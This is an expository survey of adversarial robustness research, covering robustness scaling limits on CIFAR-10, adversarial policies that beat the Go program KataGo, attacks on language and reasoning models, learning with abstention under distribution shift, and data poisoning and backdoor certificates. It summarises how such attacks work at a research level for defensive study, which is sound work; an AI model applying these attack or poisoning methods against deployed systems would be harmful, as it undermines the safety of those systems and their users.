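The last three robust accuracies may be too high, because they were measured only with AutoAttack. All three networks use MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations inside a trained network. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse seemed to raise one network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3% and another's from 71.1% to 72.1%. Adaptive attacks then reduced these to 73.1% and 68.9%, both lower than before MeanSparse was added.

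Part of the gap between robust networks and the best ordinary networks comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared robust networks only with ordinary networks of identical design, the robust ones lost an average of 7.9 points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet under the per-value limits.

A high robustness score also applies only to the kind of change tested. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks got between 22% and 39% right. Adversarial training does help, however, when results are averaged over many kinds of corruption.

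### What raised the scores

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% for a network published in 2018 to 66% in 2020 and 74% in 2024. Some entries on the RobustBench list differ mainly in one respect, so comparing them shows roughly how much each kind of improvement contributed.

Better training methods raised one network design's score from 44.0% to 58.0% between 2018 and 2022 without extra images. Adding images had a similarly large effect. A method from 2024 scored 57.1% with the original training set and 67.7% with 20 million computer-generated images added, even though the network trained with the added images was slightly smaller. Network size mattered somewhat less. Three networks trained with the same 100 million generated images scored 58.5%, 63.4% and 66.1%, from smallest to largest.

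Leaderboard results fit two explanations for the gain from generated images. A lack of data may be the main obstacle to robustness, as in the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues. But the generators learned to imitate CIFAR-10, so their images may contain little information that the original 50,000 lack. The obstacle may therefore be the training method, if adversarial training makes poor use of those 50,000 images.

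### A curve with a ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured these effects systematically. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted a curve to the results. For a network with N parameters, trained on D images from a perfect generator, the curve is

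loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48.

The loss is the TRADES loss. A second fit converts it to robust accuracy, which is roughly 1.26 − 0.75 × loss. The loss stays above 0.48 however large N and D become, so robust accuracy stays below about 90%.

The fitted curve corrects for the imperfect images that real generators produce. It gives a robust accuracy of about 74% for the largest network in the study, which has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images. That network reached 73.7% and tops the leaderboard. According to the same curve, unlimited network size would add about 4 points, unlimited images another 6, and perfect images 6 more, for a ceiling of about 90%.

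None of the three shortages in this breakdown dominates, and all of them shrink very slowly. Halving the part of the loss that depends on model size (N) and the amount of training data (D) takes about 370 times as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips of the time. Their largest run used a little over 10^21 operations.

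A better balance between network size and training data can reduce the computation needed. The study found that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same computation, a network less than a third of its size, trained on more images, scored almost one point higher.

The paper concludes from the ceiling that perfect robustness is impossible, but the curve describes only one family of networks trained in one way. The distances Yang and colleagues measured between classes would in principle allow a classifier to keep the original label on every attacked image. The ceiling also lies well beyond the measurements, so its estimated height depends on the curve keeping its shape.

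The record has not improved since 2024. This fits the prediction of slow progress but is weak evidence for it, because Bunzel reports that the newest network on the leaderboard also dates from 2024. The record could have stalled because submissions stopped, even if better results are possible.

### How people do on the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether the ceiling reflects a flaw in the test. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images. Three members of the team labelled those 2,629 images, with an average accuracy of about 64%. If people would also label the other 7,371 correctly, human accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.5%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

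Using these answers and those of GPT-4, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer showed the object in their label. For 39% of these images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%. So about 7 of the network's 26 points of error come from images whose correct label had arguably changed, a problem that Tramèr and colleagues had found with handwritten digits. The other 19 points come from images that people can mostly still recognise.

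The two figures near 90% could match by coincidence. There were only three human participants, all from the research team, and the attacks were designed to fool the network, not people. The fitted curve also has no term for changed labels.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak one

Robustness seems much easier to achieve in Go than in image classification. An attacker can only make legal moves, the best programs are far stronger than any human, and they can generate as many practice games as their computing budget allows. Playing well on average also does not conflict with playing well in the worst case, since perfect play achieves both.

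In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, when KataGo ran at superhuman settings. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters.

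The attacker loses even to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a ring and fails to save them from capture. Human experts have learned to beat several superhuman programs the same way, without a computer's help.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its training rewarded moves that work against opponents who play as it does. Its strength against such opponents was weak evidence of how well it would play against an opponent looking for its mistakes.

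### Three defences for Go

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, added positions from known attacks to the program's practice games. The second had an attacker and a defender take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design was causing the mistake.

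The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defence. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits, while the weaker transformer needs about 32,768 to match top human players.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
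| Added positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder but didn't stop them. Each round of the second defence produced a program that, with enough search, beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time, but the next attacker usually found a variation that worked. These variations look nearly the same to people and are about equally easy for them to answer. The final attacker used 26% as much computation as the defender. A different attacker beat the December 2023 program in 91% of games at 512 visits by exploiting an unrelated mistake.

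The training method is the most likely obstacle, because self-play rarely produces the positions that the attacker aims for. Data is plentiful, and amateurs easily learn the concept that KataGo lacks, so learning it should not require an enormous network. The problem resembles one studied by Gourdeau and colleagues, in which an attacker moves inputs to places the training examples don't cover. A Go program could explore the uncovered positions by playing them out, but ordinary self-play does little to encourage this.

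Missing examples can't be the whole explanation, because the defended programs trained on many such positions and still failed on variations of them. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much wider range of attacks. This would require ways of finding attacks with less computation, because attack took 18 times as much computation as defence in their nine rounds. They also don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

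### Larger language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined how size affects the robustness of language models on classification tasks such as detecting spam. Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more robust. After adversarial training that used 0.001% as much computation as the original training, robustness improved more clearly with size. Further rounds of adversarial training brought the attack's success rate below 5% for models of every size, and the gains held against a stronger version of the attack used in training.

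Larger models needed fewer training rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total, because each round used more. Models that started out more robust stayed ahead, but their lead didn't grow. On these tasks, the training method mattered more than size. An error rate below 5% against a familiar kind of attack doesn't show how the models would do against a new one. In Go, the defenders also did well against attackers they had trained on.

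### More computation at answer time

A system can also use more computation on each answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues let two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer before answering. They did no adversarial training for the tasks and didn't tell the models what kind of attack to expect. In many cases, the share of successful attacks fell toward zero as the models reasoned more.

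Longer reasoning didn't reliably help when the model's rules were ambiguous about whether a request was allowed, since an attacker could look for wording that the rules didn't clearly forbid. Some attacks also targeted the reasoning process. Zaremba and colleagues therefore describe extra reasoning as a potential source of robustness, but not as a complete defence.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning at answer time defends a model better when the parts of an attacked input resemble its training data, because the model can then recognise those parts and apply its instructions to them. If so, extra reasoning should help most in models that are already robust, for example through adversarial training. The paper reports this pattern in tests on several models and types of attack. On this account, extra reasoning can supplement robust training but can't replace it.

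The Go results show a similar limit. Against the undefended KataGo, increasing search from 4,096 to 10 million visits per move lowered the attacker's win rate only from 97% to 72%. Search helped the program trained over nine rounds much more. One new attacker beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, the final attacker from the nine rounds won 42% of games against the same program at 65,536 visits. When the network misjudges a position, more search helps only if it reveals the mistake while the stones can still be saved.

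## What can be guaranteed when test inputs may come from anywhere?

Most of the results so far assume that inputs come from the training distribution, apart from small changes by an attacker. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives two cases where this assumption fails. A system trained to find abnormalities using lung scans from before 2019 may miss signs of COVID-19. Spammers get explicit images past filters by making obvious changes, such as covering part of the picture with a large coloured rectangle. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use. No guarantee can cover every shift if the model must always answer, but much more is possible if it may abstain, which means declining to answer rather than risking an error.

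### A bound on error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bounded the error of a classifier that moves from one setting to another, such as a spam filter that gets a new user. With high probability, every classifier in a family satisfies

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + disagreement gap + sampling term + λ.

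Labelled examples from the old setting are enough to estimate the first term. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of inputs in each setting, and the disagreement gap is the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair. Estimating it requires only unlabelled inputs, because we can see whether two classifiers disagree without knowing the right answer. The sampling term accounts for the error in estimating the gap from a limited number of inputs. For a family of VC dimension 10 and a million unlabelled inputs from each setting, this term is about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence.

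The last term, λ, is the lowest total error across the two settings that any single classifier in the family can achieve. Computing λ requires correct labels from the new setting.

The proof compares a classifier h with this best joint classifier. Wherever h is wrong in the new setting, either the joint classifier is wrong too or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the new setting exceeds the rate in the old setting by at most the gap. In the old setting, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The new error of h is therefore at most the sum of its old error, the gap and λ, which is the joint classifier's total error across the two settings. If h has an old error of 3%, the gap is 4 points and λ is 2%, the new error is at most 9%, leaving out the sampling term.

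### Two worlds with the same data

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that every algorithm needs an assumption about λ. In a version of the paper's example, the training inputs are the odd numbers from 1 to 999, all labelled "no", and the test inputs are the even numbers from 0 to 998, without labels. The family consists of rules that answer "yes" below some threshold and "no" above it.

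The correct answer for every even number is "no" in one world and "yes" in another. The learner receives the same data in both worlds, so any answer it gives for an even number is wrong in one of them. Its error rates on even numbers in the two worlds add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

The disagreement gap is just 0.2 points in both worlds, because two threshold rules disagree only on the numbers between their thresholds, and any such range contains almost equally many odd and even numbers. The gap therefore doesn't reveal that λ is zero in the first world and 99.8% in the second. Many methods assume that each input keeps its correct label when the setting changes, but this assumption can't distinguish the two worlds because it holds in both.

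The same paper proved that a small λ isn't enough either if the disagreement gap is large. It also examined the popular remedy of giving more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs. In two tasks with the same training data and the same unlabelled test inputs, this remedy lowers the error from 100% to almost zero in one and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other.

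### Permission to abstain

Goldwasser and colleagues proved guarantees for a learner that may abstain. The learner trains a classifier h on n labelled examples from the ordinary distribution. An attacker who knows h then chooses n test inputs, which may differ from the training data in any way. The learner sees all the test inputs, without labels, and decides which to answer. The rule that determines the correct labels must be the same for training and test inputs, and it must belong to a known family of VC dimension d.

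The learner should give few wrong answers on the test inputs and rarely abstain on ordinary inputs. No useful limit on abstentions can hold for every set of test inputs, because an attacker may replace all of the inputs with ones that nobody could classify from the training data. But the share of test inputs on which the learner abstains is at most its abstention rate on ordinary inputs plus the share that the attacker replaced.

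The learner must see the test inputs together so that it can notice repetition. If it judged each input separately, an attacker could find one that it gets wrong and submit that input thousands of times.

The algorithm, Rejectron, searches the family for a second classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining test inputs until no such classifier exists.

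The correct rule always agrees with h on the training examples, because h fits them perfectly. If h still answered more than a share ε of all test inputs wrongly, the correct rule would qualify as the next classifier. The algorithm therefore can't stop until this error is at most ε. Each round removes more than a share ε of all test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

The algorithm also never abstains on a training example. A small number of classifiers defines the region where it abstains. Because this region is simple and contains none of the n training examples, it is unlikely to contain many new ordinary inputs, which come from the same distribution.

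With a suitable ε, both the error on the test inputs and the abstention rate on ordinary inputs are at most about

√((2d/n) × log₂(2n)).

For d = 10, this bound is 7.5% with 60,000 training examples and 60,000 test inputs, and 2% with a million of each. For some families, no learner can improve on it by more than a logarithmic factor. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data, compared with twice as much in ordinary learning.

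In the example with odd and even numbers, the outcome depends on the family of rules. If it contains the rule "yes for even numbers, no for odd ones", Rejectron finds that this rule fits the training data as well as "always no", and abstains on every even number. If the family contains only threshold rules, Rejectron answers "no" almost everywhere and fails in the second world. The guarantee doesn't cover this failure, because the correct rule is outside the family. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that if even the best rule has an error of η in both settings, no learner can guarantee that errors and abstentions together stay below order √η. Ignoring constants, this limit is 10% when η is 1%.

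Each round needs one call to a routine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on a labelled data set. The algorithm gives this routine n + 1 copies of every training example, with h's labels, and one copy of each remaining test input, with the opposite of h's label. With this many copies, disagreeing with h on even one training example adds more errors than it could remove on the test inputs. The algorithm makes few calls, but a single call can be impractical, because finding the classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard even for some very simple families of classifiers.

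### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, found efficient algorithms for a learner that accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must have low error on the test distribution. It must accept with high probability if the test inputs follow the training distribution. The test distribution can be anything, but the training inputs must follow a known distribution, such as a Gaussian.

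Their main method computes the test inputs' moments, which are averages of products of a few coordinates. If any moment differs noticeably from its value under the training distribution, the learner rejects the test set. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as its prediction.

Comparing the moments of the training and test inputs works for families in which every rule lies between two polynomials that are close together on the training distribution. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average over a set of inputs depends only on the moments of those inputs. If the test inputs have nearly the same moments as the training distribution, the two polynomials are also close together on the test inputs, and the correct rule, which lies between them, has little room to behave differently.

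For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the centre of the data, a related method runs in time polynomial in the number of dimensions and 1/ε. Other families are much harder. Learning a convex region under a Gaussian distribution takes about 2^√d steps in d dimensions without a test for shift, but any learner that must also run such a test needs about 2^d. For d = 100, ignoring constants, that is 2^100 steps instead of 2^10.

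A learner of this kind may reject harmless shifts, since it only has to accept when the two distributions match. Even when the test passes, no such learner can guarantee an error below a constant times λ if no rule in the family fits both settings perfectly.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proved that without assumptions about the training distribution, an efficient method for rejecting whole test sets gives an efficient method for deciding about each input, and vice versa. This is surprising because rejecting a whole test set seems much easier. If a learner rejects after seeing m training inputs and m test inputs, it has distinguished the two kinds, so some rule that looks at a single input must also distinguish them slightly better than chance, with an advantage of about 1/m. Combining many such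 rules divides the input space into regions where the original learner accepts, regions with almost only training inputs, and regions with almost only test inputs. The new learner abstains in the last of these.

Because of the equivalence, an efficient learner of either kind for linear classifiers, with no assumptions about the data, would solve the long-standing open problem of efficiently learning rules that answer "yes" if at least one of several lists of conditions holds in full. But an efficient algorithm for linear classifiers does exist if the learner can, before seeing the test set, ask for the correct labels of inputs it chooses.

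### Inputs injected into a stream

Many systems have to answer each input before the next one arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) models this setting with a sequence of T inputs, each either drawn from the ordinary distribution or chosen freely by an attacker. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct label. Every wrong answer counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary. The learner never finds out which inputs the attacker injected.

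Suppose the correct rule is "yes above a threshold", with the threshold somewhere between 0 and 1. If the learner must always answer, an attacker can keep submitting the midpoint of the range where the threshold may still lie. If the threshold is random, the learner is wrong half the time, however long this continues.

Now suppose the learner may abstain and knows that ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It can give the answer that fits the larger part of the remaining range, so each mistake at least halves the range. After 20 mistakes, the range is narrower than one millionth, and the learner then abstains on any input inside it. In a million rounds, it makes at most 20 mistakes and, on average, abstains on at most one ordinary input. The attacker can inject any number of inputs into the range without raising either limit.

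Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, proved a similar guarantee for every family of finite VC dimension d. If the learner knows the ordinary distribution, then for any β above zero it makes at most

d × ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3) mistakes

and abstains on an average of at most 2T/β ordinary inputs. With a million inputs and β = T, that is about 48 mistakes per unit of VC dimension and two unnecessary abstentions. Goel and colleagues had conjectured a bound of this form, but their own grew with d² instead of d.

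A learner that isn't given the ordinary distribution does much worse, because injected inputs in its history distort its estimate of what is ordinary. Blanchard and colleagues showed that it can keep mistakes to order T^α and unnecessary abstentions to order d × T^(1−α), for any α from 0 up to 1, and that no learner can do better in general. Balancing the two gives about √(dT) of each, or 1,000 when d = 1 and T is a million. In February 2026, the best general guarantee, from *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, was of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000. The guarantee from Blanchard and colleagues holds even if the learner sees the correct label only when it answers, as is common in practice.

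These results assume that the attacker plans all injections in advance. Against an attacker who reacts to the learner, Blanchard and colleagues' bound for linear classifiers with p weights contains an extra term of order p⁵ log⁵ T. Ignoring constants, this term exceeds T when T is a million, even with only two weights.

Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, gives a better bound for this case. For ten weights and a million inputs, its formulas allow about 5,000 mistakes and 76,000 unnecessary abstentions, again ignoring constants. The learner uses pairs of classifiers in which one answers "yes" wherever the other does and possibly on more inputs. A pair answers only when both classifiers agree. The learner divides the stream into blocks and, in each block, uses only pairs that agree on all inputs from earlier blocks, so it rarely abstains on new ordinary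 inputs. For each input, it chooses a pair at random, giving less weight to pairs that have made mistakes. The method also works for neural networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. It can also handle arbitrary labels, in which case the guarantee limits how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best classifier in the family.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A simpler plan is to use only ordinary examples to train a detector that separates ordinary inputs from unfamiliar ones. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that this is impossible in several settings and gave conditions under which it can succeed. Some practical tasks may meet those conditions. If the same input can be either ordinary or unfamiliar, no detector can be perfect. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection can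 be unlearnable even when the two kinds of input never overlap.

For example, suppose there are two million possible inputs, of which a randomly chosen million are ordinary and the rest are unfamiliar. A detector trained on 1,000 ordinary inputs will recognise only 0.1% of new ordinary ones, and it can only guess about any other input because it has no information about it. Five million examples would cover more than 99% of the ordinary inputs, but real input spaces are far too large to cover this way. A detector for images therefore has to assume something about how ordinary images resemble one another.

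The abstaining learners described above avoid this problem because they don't have to recognise unfamiliar inputs. They can answer an unfamiliar input if all the rules that fit the data agree on it.

### Detecting attacked inputs

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that with unlimited computing time, detecting small adversarial changes is not much easier than classifying the changed inputs correctly. Suppose that, on some share of inputs, a model answers correctly when the input is unaltered and either abstains or still answers correctly after any change of size up to ε. That model can be turned into a classifier that always answers and resists changes of size up to ε/2 on at least as large a share of inputs.

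The classifier first runs the detector and uses its answer if there is one. If the detector abstains, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of the changed input for one that the detector answers, and uses that answer. The search always succeeds, because the original input is within that distance and the detector answers it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of the changed input and therefore within ε of the original, so the detector's answer there must be correct.

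The converse also holds. A classifier that resists changes up to ε/2 becomes a detector that works up to ε if it abstains whenever some input within ε/2 gets a different answer. Certificates make this practical because the model can abstain whenever it can't certify its answer, though it will then also abstain on some inputs where its answer was robust.

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. A detector that handles changes of 8/255 per pixel on 90% of CIFAR-10 images implies a classifier that resists changes of 4/255 on 90% of them. The best known classifier at the time managed about 79%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known. The claims could still be true, because the implied classifiers would be too slow to run, and unlimited computing time might make such robustness possible. But Tramèr argued that a lack of data seemed to limit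 robustness more than a lack of computation did, and the conversion adds no data. Later attacks completely defeated many of these detectors.

Limits that hold for every classifier therefore also apply to detectors at twice the distance. These limits include the conflict between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues constructed and the need for extra data that Schmidt and colleagues showed. Limits that concern only computing time don't carry over to detectors. For the cryptographic tasks described earlier, an efficient algorithm might learn a robust detector even though no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier.

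### The cost of abstaining

How bad it is to abstain depends on what happens next. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. If it abstains, it just waits, as it would have without guessing. Goel and colleagues mention a doctor who declines to diagnose a patient and a self-driving car that hands control to its driver. The patient still needs treatment and the car is still moving, so a safe outcome depends on someone else being ready to act.

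Suppose an attacker replaces 30% of a test set. With 60,000 examples and a VC dimension of 10, Rejectron may give wrong answers on up to 7.5% of the test inputs and abstain on up to 37.5%. A classifier that always answers and is wrong on exactly the replaced inputs has an error of 30%. In this worst case, Rejectron is better only if an abstention is less than 60% as bad as a wrong answer.

An attacker may also want the system to stop answering. If the attacker injects 900,000 of the million inputs in a stream, a learner that abstains on all of them satisfies every guarantee above, yet the system is mostly out of service.

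A classifier can also abstain more often for some groups of people than for others. Goldwasser and colleagues cite commercial programs that classified gender from photographs and were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their training data contained mostly light-skinned faces. A version that abstained on unfamiliar faces would make fewer mistakes but still serve dark-skinned people worse. In such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more varied training data, even at greater expense, or not using machine learning at all.

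## What can be guaranteed when training data or the model has been tampered with?

The abstaining learners of the previous section rely on genuine training examples to decide which answers are safe, so an attacker who can alter those examples or the finished model undermines those decisions. If the attacker controls only a small share of the data, a learner can still guarantee a low average error. Guarantees for individual answers usually hold only under less tampering, and methods for cleaning a tampered model need strong assumptions about the task.

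### How much corrupted data a learner can tolerate

In the standard model, called malicious noise, each training example has a probability η of falling into the hands of an attacker, who can replace it with any input and any label. The attacker knows the correct rule and everything the learner has seen so far. The learner's error still counts only genuine inputs. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that for almost every family of classifiers, a learner can guarantee an error below e only if

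η < e / (1 + e).

For an error of 5%, the attacker's share must be below 4.8%, or one example in 21.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose 95% of emails are copies of message A and 5% are copies of message B. Two rules both classify A as legitimate, but one classifies B as spam and the other as legitimate. The attacker controls, on average, one of every 21 training examples and always submits B with the wrong label. The other 20 are genuine, 19 of them A and one B. Whichever rule is correct, the learner therefore sees 19 copies of A, one B labelled "spam" and one B labelled "legitimate". More data doesn't help, and choosing the wrong label for B gives an error of 5%. The argument also applies to an attacker with a larger share, who can use the excess to submit genuine examples.

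Random labelling mistakes do much less damage. If 40% of labels flip at random, a perfect rule disagrees with 40% of the labels and a rule with 5% error disagrees with 41%. The best rule still has the fewest disagreements, so a learner can find it with enough data at any flip rate below 50%. By the formula Diochnos gives, a flip rate of 40% multiplies the number of examples needed by 25. Learning is no harder if an attacker decides which of the randomly selected labels to flip. The malicious attacker is more dangerous because they can also choose the inputs, and so can concentrate false examples on a rare message that has few genuine examples to outweigh them.

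The limit of Kearns and Li applies to classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input. In the email example, a classifier that tosses a coin whenever it sees B has an error of 2.5% under either rule. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proved that randomness can halve the error for every family of finite VC dimension, with a number of examples proportional to that dimension. The attacker's share can then approach 9.1% for an error of 5%, which matches the limit of 2e/(1 + 2e) for error e in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025). If no single input is common, a fixed classifier can do about as well, because the learner can toss the coin for each input in advance.

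### Attackers who choose which examples to replace

In the nasty noise model, a stronger attacker sees the whole clean data set before choosing which examples to corrupt. The table shows the lowest error that Blanc lists for each case when the attacker corrupts 5% of the examples and the learner has plenty of data.

| Attacker | Fixed answers | Randomised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 5.3% | 2.6% |
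| Nasty | 10% | 7.5% |
| Nasty, but the learner knows the distribution of genuine inputs | 10% | 5% |

These figures ignore computing time. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when learners have to work for every distribution of inputs, an efficient learner that withstands malicious noise can be turned into an efficient one that withstands nasty noise. If the first has error e at noise rate η, the second has an error of about e(1 − η) + η at the same rate. At a rate of 5%, an error of 5.3% becomes 10%, the best possible for fixed answers.

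The answer changes if the learner only has to work for one known distribution. Assuming that one-way functions exist, Blanc and colleagues constructed tasks that an efficient learner can learn under malicious noise, but on which no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at a thousandth of the rate. Such tasks exist for any smaller fraction too. The gap shrinks to a factor of two for learners that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding the same input once with each label doesn't affect them. Against such a learner, a malicious attacker can replace a genuine example by adding two corrupted ones, a copy with the opposite label to cancel it and another example to take its place.

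### Estimating an average

The same reasoning gives exact limits for a simpler problem, estimating the centre of a Gaussian distribution from partly corrupted data. An attacker can move the mean any distance with a single extreme value, but the median is much harder to move. If the attacker controls 5% of the values and places them all far to the right, the median moves to the point that exceeds 52.6% of the genuine values, which is only 0.066 standard deviations from the centre.

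If an attacker controls 5% of the values in a sample from a Gaussian, no method can guarantee an estimate of the centre with an error below 0.066 standard deviations, even with unlimited data. Two Gaussians whose centres are 0.132 standard deviations apart overlap so much that the attacker can make the data look the same in both cases. Any estimate is then at least 0.066 standard deviations from one of the two centres.

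In many dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate lets these errors add up. With 10,000 coordinates, the total error can reach 0.066 × √10,000, or 6.6 standard deviations. In 2016, Diakonikolas and colleagues found an efficient method for Gaussian data whose total error is nearly proportional to the corrupted share in any number of dimensions. Corrupted examples that move the average far also make the data vary too much in some direction, and the method uses this to detect them.

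A common way to average data with a few extreme values is to divide it into batches, average each batch and take the median of the averages. But one corrupted value can ruin a batch's average, and if 5% of values are corrupted, about 64% of batches of 20 contain at least one, so the median can be ruined too. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) instead takes the median of each batch and averages the medians. Corrupted values can move a batch's median far only if they make up about half the batch, and the probability of that in this example is about one in 90 million. The paper proves that this method works for symmetric distributions, however extreme the corrupted values are, and uses it in a defence against backdoors.

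### Certifying that one answer is correct

A model with low average error can still be wrong on the particular input an attacker targets. A company might poison a review filter's training data just to get its own reviews accepted, which would barely change the filter's overall error. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, therefore studied learners that state with each answer how large a share of corrupted training data that answer can tolerate. The answer must be correct if the attacker altered no more than that share, even if the attacker knew the input in advance. The only other assumption is that the correct rule belongs to the family of rules the learner considers.

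To certify an answer, the learner finds the rule with the fewest training errors among those that label the input "spam", and does the same for "legitimate". Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, and the best "spam" rule makes 30 errors while the best "legitimate" rule makes 400. The correct rule fits every genuine example, so if the attacker altered at most 399 examples, it makes at most 399 errors and must label the input "spam". The learner therefore answers "spam" with a tolerated share of 3.99%. If the best rules of both kinds fit equally well, it abstains.

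No other learner can certify more inputs against every attack of a given size. Suppose some rule disagrees with the correct one on 2% of the clean examples and on the input to be certified. An attacker who can alter 1% of the examples can relabel half of those on which the rules disagree. The altered data are then equally close to clean data from either rule, so no learner can determine which rule is correct or certify a label for that input.

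How many inputs the learner can certify depends on the task. Balcan and colleagues give the example of linear classifiers on inputs spread evenly over a nine-dimensional ball. With 1% of the data poisoned and enough examples, the learner certifies more than 80% of inputs. The uncertified share can grow in proportion to the square root of the dimension, so by the same formula, certifying 80% in 784 dimensions requires a poisoned share of about 0.1% or less. For large neural networks, the method would certify almost nothing, because such networks can fit the training data perfectly while giving a new input either label.

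### Certificates from voting

A weaker certificate shows that tampering would not have changed the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. Levine and Feizi's method divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. If each example is assigned to a part based only on its own content, adding or removing one example affects only one model.

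Suppose we divide 50,000 images into 250 parts of 200 and train one model on each part, and the models cast 160 votes for "cat", 70 for "dog" and 20 for other classes. Adding or removing one image can switch at most one vote from "cat" to "dog", which narrows the lead of 90 by two. After 44 changes, "cat" still leads by 116 to 114. The certificate therefore covers 44 images, or 0.09% of the data. More parts allow a larger lead but leave each model with fewer images.

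### Certificates from differential privacy

A backdoor attack can change both the training data and the input that sets off the backdoor. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses differential privacy to certify answers against both changes at once. This property of randomised procedures was designed to protect the people whose data they use. It limits how much a small change to the data can affect the result. Specifically, the probability of any outcome before the change is at most exp(a) times its probability afterwards, plus b, for small numbers a and b.

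The same limit restricts an attacker. If a randomised procedure answers "cat" with probability p on the untampered data and input, then after any covered change it does so with a probability of at least

exp(−a) × (p − b).

Suppose random noise during training gives a = 0.3 and b = 0.005 for the allowed changes to the training data, and noise added to the input gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.005 for the allowed changes to the input. A simple rule adds these to get a = 0.5 and b = 0.01 for both changes together. If the procedure answers "cat" 90% of the time, it still does so at least 54% of the time after both changes, so "cat" keeps its majority. With a combined a of 0.6, the certificate would fail because the guarantee would drop to 49%.

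*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* gets stronger certificates than this addition rule by tracking the smallest possible b for every value of a and combining the resulting curves numerically. It applies the method to handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, combining randomized smoothing of the input with either the partition-and-vote method above or a private form of gradient descent, which limits each example's influence on every update and adds noise. With noisy training, p is a probability over training runs, so estimating it requires training many models.

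### Poisoned documents in language-model training

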